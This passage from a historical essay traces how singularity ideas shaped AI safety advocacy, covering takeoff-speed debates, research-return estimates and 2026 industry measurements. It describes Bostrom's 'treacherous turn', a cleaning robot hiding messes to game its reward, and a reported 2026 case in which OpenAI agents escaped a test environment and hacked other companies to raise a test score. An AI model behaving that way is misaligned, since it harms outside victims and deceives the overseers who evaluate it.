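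Muehlhauser's answer to the third objection had more influence on how advocates later made their case. He said the institute's mission didn't depend on a fast takeoff, though people understandably thought it did, given the institute's name and Yudkowsky's writings. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they wouldn't necessarily do what people liked, that research could improve the odds, and that hardly anyone was doing that research. This claim is weaker than Good's and therefore harder to refute. It also gives less reason for urgency, because in a gradual transition later researchers would know much more about the machines they had to make safe.

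### Selling the name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Institute's brand, the Singularity Summit and the domain singularity.org. It did not disclose the price. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of the word "Singularity" had broadened since 2000.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) presented the sale as part of a larger change. The institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement, and Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the courses in clear thinking. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". In November four people had spent a week at the institute's offices working on a mathematical problem about Friendly AI, partly to find out how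 large such a team should be. One of them, Paul Christiano, later became the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. The institute also gave a $1,000 prize to its longtime critic Bill Hibbard and made him a research associate.

The newsletter claimed that the institute had argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was an existential risk. That is at best misleading, because at the start of 2000 Yudkowsky was urging people to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

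On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because of confusion with Singularity University, but it had also done market research before choosing the new one. Researchers had told it they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said the name should be very general because the institute's activities might change. MIRI said its mission "remains the same".

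Timelines explains the new name as a better description of the institute's focus on AI research. That was part of the new name's appeal, but the institute needed one anyway because it had sold the old one. The sale removed a word that embarrassed some of the people the institute hoped to hire, without requiring anyone to give up the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### *Superintelligence* and the new donors

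Nick Bostrom dropped the word too. In *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, he complained that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired a utopian aura. He preferred "intelligence explosion". He described its speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine does most of its own design work, that effort grows with the machine's ability. If each further unit of ability takes the same effort, ability grows exponentially. It can become infinite at a finite date only if further units become easier to gain.

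Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb most of what people have written. This might cause a large jump in ability, but as with Yudkowsky's spare hardware, the machine could benefit only once. The formula shows what people disagree about, but Bostrom had no measurements to settle it.

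Bostrom also named older parts of the argument. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, as in his earlier example of a machine that makes paperclips. A machine makes a "treacherous turn" if it behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can correct it. Neither idea requires a runaway, but without one, a single machine is much less likely to gain the decisive lead over everyone else that Bostrom described.

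The book reached people the institute had not. Elon Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers in August 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with others, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and safety advocates. An open letter after the conference called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase that people who had never worried about superintelligence could accept. Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research, about ten times what the Singularity Institute had received in donations in 2012. In July the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

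These events also changed Karnofsky's mind. By 2015 he was running Open Philanthropy, which advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that in 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he found that most AI researchers weren't interested, or feared looking unserious.

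Karnofsky had expected researchers to ignore or ridicule *Superintelligence*, because its message seemed very similar to MIRI's. But Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. No AI researcher he knew of used his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and this made him think agents might be easier to build than tools.

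It was reasonable to stop relying on objections that nobody had made. But the lack of a good counterargument in 2015 doesn't show that the danger was real, and Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody was clearly an expert on it. He also wrote that much of the attention to the subject had come from effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them had read the same blogs as MIRI's donors.

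Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to Musk's money for the 2015 grants. The next year, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the subject a major priority. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million by October 2016, including $5.5 million for a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. By July 2022 it had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is about nine times the lifetime total from Thiel's foundation.

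### The case without a runaway

In 2013 Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two science advisers to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), went with Karnofsky to discuss strategy with MIRI, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2016 Amodei and Steinhardt published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and three other researchers from Google and OpenAI. They argued that researchers didn't need to invoke superintelligence to study accidents, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

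Their main example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- It might cover up a mess if its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It might do poor work that its owner rarely has time to check.
- It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
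- It might use habits from an office in a factory, where they are unsafe.

The second problem is a small version of Yudkowsky's machine that fills the solar system with smiley faces, but researchers could study it in video games and simple robots, test remedies, and publish the results at ordinary conferences. This answered Karnofsky's complaint about theories nobody could test. Bostrom's fear of a treacherous turn remained, because a remedy that works on weak systems might fail on one clever enough to recognise a test.

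In February 2018 Christiano defended a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes more than 23 years to double. Even in his "slow" takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has. People who expect a slow takeoff also expect AI to transform the world earlier than those who expect a fast one, because powerful systems would have large effects before any became superhuman.

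Christiano's main reason was that many people would be trying to build useful AI, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of any system first. Yudkowsky had often pointed to human evolution as a counterexample, because fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceflight. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large improvement in that ability could come suddenly. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

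AI has so far improved through a series of models that companies could sell, as Christiano expected, though world output is not yet doubling every four years. This record is weaker evidence of what would happen if machines took over most AI research, because until recently people did nearly all of it.

The versions of the argument support different policies:

| Version | What it assumes | Policies it supports |
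|---|---|---|
| Fast runaway | The first system to improve itself quickly leaves everyone else behind | Get its goals right beforehand or forbid anyone to build it, without waiting for clear warnings |
| Slow takeoff | Each generation of AI has large effects before the next one arrives | Test every generation, regulate the companies, and tighten the rules as evidence accumulates |
| No takeoff | Systems with flawed goals cause harm at any level of ability | Safety engineering, incident reports, and limits on risky uses |

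Believing the fast version of the argument doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence first or keep anyone from building it. Yudkowsky believed it both in 2001, when he wanted his own group to build the first one, and in 2023, when he wanted nobody to build one. By then he had lost hope that anyone would learn to control a superintelligence's goals in time.

### Calls for a halt

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the advocates a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk, Russell and tens of thousands of others signed it, but no major company paused. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a worry that doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

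Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In 2000 he had told his supporters to be ready to evade any law against AI, but now he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike.

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed them to very little, and because it gave no mechanism for extinction, people who disagreed about takeoff could all sign it.

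MIRI gave up movement-building for research in 2012. In January 2024 it reversed that decision, announcing that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work because it thought research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. They expect that a superintelligence with such accidental goals would use up the resources people need to live.

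The book discusses AIs that build smarter AIs, but the argument works just as well if human engineers make the last few improvements. It depends more on people having no second chance after a failure. If they could stop and correct a misaligned system, they could learn from their mistakes as engineers usually do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which nobody could own more than a handful of the most advanced chips without international monitoring. That would be a reasonable restriction to avoid near-certain extinction, but very few governments would accept it for a danger they consider merely possible.

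In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an appeal that was easier to support, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. They did not have to agree on how superintelligence would arise. The statement didn't explain how a government could recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

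### Altman's gentle singularity

The word "singularity" had meanwhile returned in a hopeful forecast by the head of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that life after this point was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Altman used the old terms loosely. Vinge's horizon was the point beyond which nobody could predict events, but Altman went on to predict that AI would find new insights in 2026 and robots would do real-world tasks in 2027. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The more sympathetic *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* described the forecast as a set of feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research and leads to robots that build the infrastructure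 for more powerful AI. Described this way, the forecast combines Good's loop with Kurzweil's smooth curve.

Altman thought the change would feel gentle because people quickly get used to wonders, but he also wrote that companies must first solve the problem of making AI systems pursue what people really want. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to reassure people when the default outcome was clearly not fine. Altman was right that life had stayed fairly normal, but this is weak evidence about the next stage because accelerating growth also looks undramatic in its early years.

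### Pacing the frontier

Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, warned of serious danger in January 2026 but distanced himself from the older advocates. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that its proponents often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

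On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused some training, and Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Fortune (2026) noted that remarks by Altman and Musk that month had brought new attention to the term "singularity".

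The breach looks like the example of the cleaning robot that covers up a mess, though it was far larger in scale and had victims outside the laboratory. It was not an intelligence explosion.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

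The letter starts from the companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research", and warns that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. Good described the same feedback, but he was certain of the result. The people who signed were well placed to judge how much of their own work machines could do. Their employers also benefit when investors believe that such machines are close, but asking the government for a means of slowing development seems unlikely to be meant as advertising.

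CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound stronger than it was. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, not to start slowing it in July.

The difference matters because of the dilemma in the Axios headline. As an invented example, suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better slowing down together than racing together. If they could quickly detect cheating and respond, a company that raced alone would keep its 4 only briefly, and an agreement might hold. Vinge had assumed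 in 1993 that no such agreement was possible.

The signatories hoped that the US government would support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, in the words CNN quoted. One such tool might be to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could detect cheating. A company would lose little of its lead by letting them in, but an agreement to slow down would work only if rivals, eventually including those in China, did too.

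## The runaway claim made precise and tested, 2008 to 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" warned that nobody can predict how much automated AI research would speed up progress. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated much the same question in 2008, with very little data. Since then a philosopher has split Good's paragraph into numbered premises, and economists have expressed the most doubtful premise as a quantity they can estimate. Their estimates still fall on both sides of the threshold for a runaway.

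### One system or many

The debate took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for millions to develop tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the best tools to itself until it can undercut almost every industry. Tools do help people make better tools, but by Hanson's count this had changed the world economy's growth rate no more than three times. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the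 early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the tools left the engineers' brains unchanged, which made the loop too weak. Similarly, evolution produced cats and butterflies, but their genes almost never changed how evolution works, with sexual reproduction one of the few exceptions. A self-improving AI would redesign the intelligence that does the designing. He compared this to a man pushing a wheelbarrow whose speed, at first constant, becomes proportional to the distance he has covered. The distance then grows exponentially, but it does not reach infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky expected faster growth than this because he thought technological progress had already been accelerating without such a loop.

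Hanson checked this against the past, reasoning that if changes to the designer matter most, they should coincide with the biggest accelerations. He found that humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar factor, though on Yudkowsky's view the arrival of humans should have raised them far more. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and admitted that he hadn't thought of farming. Hanson then asked why a future change of this kind should speed up growth if past ones hadn't. His objection weakens the historical argument but not the proposed mechanism, because no earlier designer could rewrite itself.

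Hanson thought that some time in the next century the world economy might switch, over several years, to growing 100 or 1,000 times faster. But he objected to the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind. By his estimate, a machine that started out weak and took over the world in a week would need more than 60 doublings in ability, or one every three hours or less. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its power would make it only a million times more powerful. He suspected that most of what makes a mind capable is accumulated "content", which developers can share and copy, rather than a few insights into its "architecture".

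Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more. He also rejected the timetable Hanson attributed to him. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year left to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for that long.

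So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about rivals, since several companies have used similar methods to build systems of similar ability within months of one another. But he also had hopes for Cyc, a project to give a machine common sense by entering facts by hand, and the successful systems learned from huge amounts of text instead. Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is about being able to learn fits these systems better, though he also said he was "emphatically" not using neural networks, the technique they are built on. Neither man's record shows what would happen if a company automated its research and stopped releasing the results, because Hanson's case depends on ideas leaking out.

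### The premise nobody tested

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted sceptics to say exactly which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than any human. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

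1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", which are disasters, shortages or decisions that stop intelligent systems from building their successors. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's timeline is much longer than Vinge's.

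For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve the methods they use to make things. There are exceptions, since getting better at sexual reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children, and copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. But he expected engineers to find a method, such as machine learning, that they could improve to build more intelligent systems.

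The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, as Good's argument allows, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

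Chalmers saw some reason to expect steady gains. He wrote that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is rather thin support, because the thesis is about designing something more intelligent than oneself, which Turing could not do.

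He also showed that the argument can work without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It needs an ability, such as programming, that helps machines create successors with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about. A runaway in programming might therefore bring much smaller gains in judgement or scientific taste.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent smarter-than-human AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

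A journal then published 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity and seven that wholeheartedly rejected it, with most of the others sympathetic. Only three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as at least a certain size, which is correct but leaves open whether machines could keep taking such steps. Hanson called the conclusion too weak to matter, because average IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade. Chalmers replied that at that rate they would gain 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. He was mildly disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

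### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky took up that thesis three years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much additional ability an AI gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explained it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

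In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So for the same k, the delays determine whether anyone has time to shut the reactor down.

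Yudkowsky described three cases for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose that w units of work bring a gain of only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units bring a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting this raises it to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking, and the economy grows faster without any one system racing ahead. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every month to year.
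- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the gains arrive promptly. An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

His evidence for the third case came from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better minds had not become exponentially harder to find. He acknowledged that this was a great simplification. The inference is also subject to a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised against a related argument of Chalmers's. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so our own history may make intelligence look easier to improve than it is.

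Yudkowsky had no measurements of k, and he doubted that anyone could calculate it as precisely as Fermi had calculated his. He asked each side to write down the curve it believed in and say which historical facts would contradict it. This was an advance on Good's "unquestionably" because evidence could now count against the claim.

### Thorstad's case against

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the evidence mostly counts against the hypothesis. It requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours, and he thought so strong a claim needed much better support than Chalmers or Bostrom had given it. He expected good ideas to become harder to find, and thought a single slow step could hold up a whole process. Hardware also faces physical limits, and more computing power often brings disappointingly small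 gains. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, steady improvement has required exponentially more computing.

His point about ideas draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This seems to count against a runaway, but the same figures can also be read as supporting one. Research effort had doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the transistors had been doing the research, their number would have risen far more than enough to offset the growing difficulty.

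The chip industry had no runaway because people did the research, so its falling research productivity does not by itself refute the hypothesis. But chips are an unusually favourable example. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25 percent.

Thorstad's other points are harder to answer. As Chalmers argued, human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. That leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show that machines would improve at an accelerating pace.

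### More or less than one doubling

Economists who study AI write r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research force. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. An r above 1 corresponds to an exponent a above 1 in the growth equation and a hardness factor f below 2 in the illustration of Hanson's objection.

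Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. The next table shows how much the outcome varies across that range, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, that nothing else slows it, and that the first doubling takes a year.

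| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | 8 years | about 18,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 years |

At the middle value there is a runaway, but for a long time it would look much like ordinary exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden allowed for returns that fall as software approaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The model's most important inputs are partly guesses, so these figures are better read as the two researchers' considered judgement.

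The assumption that nothing else holds up the research may well be wrong. AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive chips, and a million automated researchers with the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Suppose that research output depends on computing power C and thinking L in this way:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

When computing (C) and thinking (L) are both at 1, output is 1. If computing stays at 1, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.8, and an infinite amount raises it only to 2. If thinking can substitute for computing, for example because cleverer researchers need fewer experiments, output keeps rising as thinking increases.

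In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing from four AI companies to test whether thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research. In one version of their analysis it substituted easily, which would permit a runaway in software. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it hardly substituted at all, which would rule a runaway out. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

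The economist William Nordhaus had asked a similar question about the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, he argued that the answer depends on whether information can replace ordinary inputs. If computing, which was rapidly getting cheaper, could easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy should have grown and economic growth should have accelerated. Otherwise, the inputs that computers don't supply would become the bottleneck. Most of his tests came out negative, and the few favourable trends moved so slowly that he put any singularity about a century or more away. His data predate today's AI systems, so they provide little evidence about machines that can do research. His method is still useful because it tests for runaway growth using investment and output rather than chip speed.

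### What the companies measured in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures about their own research. In a June 2026 essay, "When AI builds itself", Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

That is a very fast change, but the share of code a machine writes does not measure the speed of research. In a hypothetical example, researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes this part ten times faster. The work then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time it took before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant code would raise this only to about 1.7. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

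In the same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is more relevant to the runaway claim because it concerns who directs the work rather than who types it. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions.

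The independent evidence is mixed. METR also estimates the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months according to more recent estimates. Progress therefore sped up, but companies were also spending far more on chips and staff, which would have sped it up without any feedback from AI. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI abilities had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither measure has a natural unit, so the same progress can look steady on one and accelerating on the other.

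AI did less well on direct tests of research ability. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks.

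A runaway should produce faster progress with the same number of people and chips, and nobody has yet shown that convincingly. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about what happens when machines do nearly all the research, because people still choose most of the questions and judge the answers. A September paper by more than 20 researchers mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If that happens, there will be much better data for testing the claim.

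### How the forecasts did

The forecasters' dates can be judged more easily than the mechanism. This is how they stood in October 2026:

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Failed | Nobody built one |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open | The window has about four years left |
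| Yudkowsky (1996): a singularity by 2021 | Failed | The year passed without one |
| Yudkowsky (1998): a transhuman AI within five years, given enough computing power and a Manhattan Project | Too vague to judge | Nobody gave him the project |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Open | About three years remain |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | Open | Nineteen years remain |

Yudkowsky withdrew his 2021 date long before it arrived. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer relied on hardware trends. Only the forecasts with later dates are still open, so the table is not evidence that their method was better.

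Vinge set himself the hardest test in a 2007 talk, when he described the singularity as the creation of minds that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Today's systems beat experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they are far from surpassing humans in every dimension. Even if somebody builds such a mind by 2030, this would confirm only the predicted date. Kurzweil and Vinge could both be right about when human-level machines arrive, and Good could still be wrong about what those machines would do next.

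Vinge suggested in 1998 that software might never keep up with hardware. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he imagined such a world reaching an equilibrium in which hardware mostly stops improving. In this scenario, some programmers are relieved to finally have time to do things properly, but in practice they either dig through old software or rebuild what already exists.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) imagines in more detail how the singularity might fail to arrive. In this scenario, large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and attempts at total automation fail most spectacularly. Customers then stop wanting faster chips, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching any physical barrier. Vinge calls this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 old nerds in retirement homes are asking where the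 singularity is.

He thought civilisation might then return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, enjoy a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, or go through repeated cycles of collapse and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe.

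The symptoms he listed are the opposite of what happened in the first half of the 2020s. Demand for powerful chips exceeded supply, and machines took over much of the programming. This counts against the particular failure he described, but not against one in which software keeps improving while each improvement is harder than the last.

This kind of evidence can hardly test one version of his claim. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described a hard takeoff that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. If that is possible, years of steady progress don't rule it out. But someone who expects no warning signs can't cite any as evidence that it is coming.

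## How far the singularity idea explains AI safety advocacy

People who expected runaway growth in machine intelligence founded the first organisation that campaigned for AI safety. Some critics conclude from this that the movement is a belief system expressed in technical terms. Its defenders answer that the history is irrelevant, or that the critics describe it inaccurately.

The singularity idea explains AI safety advocacy to the extent that, without it, the advocacy would have started later, stayed smaller or had different goals. Because this can't be tested directly, scholars look for people who belonged to both movements, funding from believers in the singularity, and arguments that safety campaigners adopted from those believers.

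Anders Sandberg went from the Extropians list to Bostrom's institute, and Yudkowsky went from the Singularitarians to MIRI. Such overlaps in membership are easy to document, but they don't show which belief made someone act. Yudkowsky believed in the singularity both when he wanted AI as fast as possible and when he wanted to make it safe.

Funding is better evidence of what donors hoped for than of what recipients believe. Thiel and Tallinn both supported the Singularity Institute, probably for different reasons. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that some computer science professors used grants from the FTX Future Fund to get a semester free of teaching. The fund's owner, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, wanted to spread a particular view of the future, but the professors thought of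 the money as an ordinary grant. Such money can still change a field, because it affects which questions people have time to study.

Borrowed arguments are harder to identify, since two people can notice the same problem independently. The resemblance between the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine is weak evidence of borrowing on its own. Stronger evidence is that Amodei and Christiano had discussed the subject with MIRI years before they worked on the paper.

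### Apocalypse in technical form

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found the same three elements in both:

| Element | In ancient apocalypses | In Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | The faithful suffer under evil rulers | The body limits the mind and then dies |
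| A perfect new world | God establishes a heavenly kingdom | Intelligent machines spread through the universe |
| Transformed human beings | The dead rise in purified bodies | People upload their minds or merge with machines |

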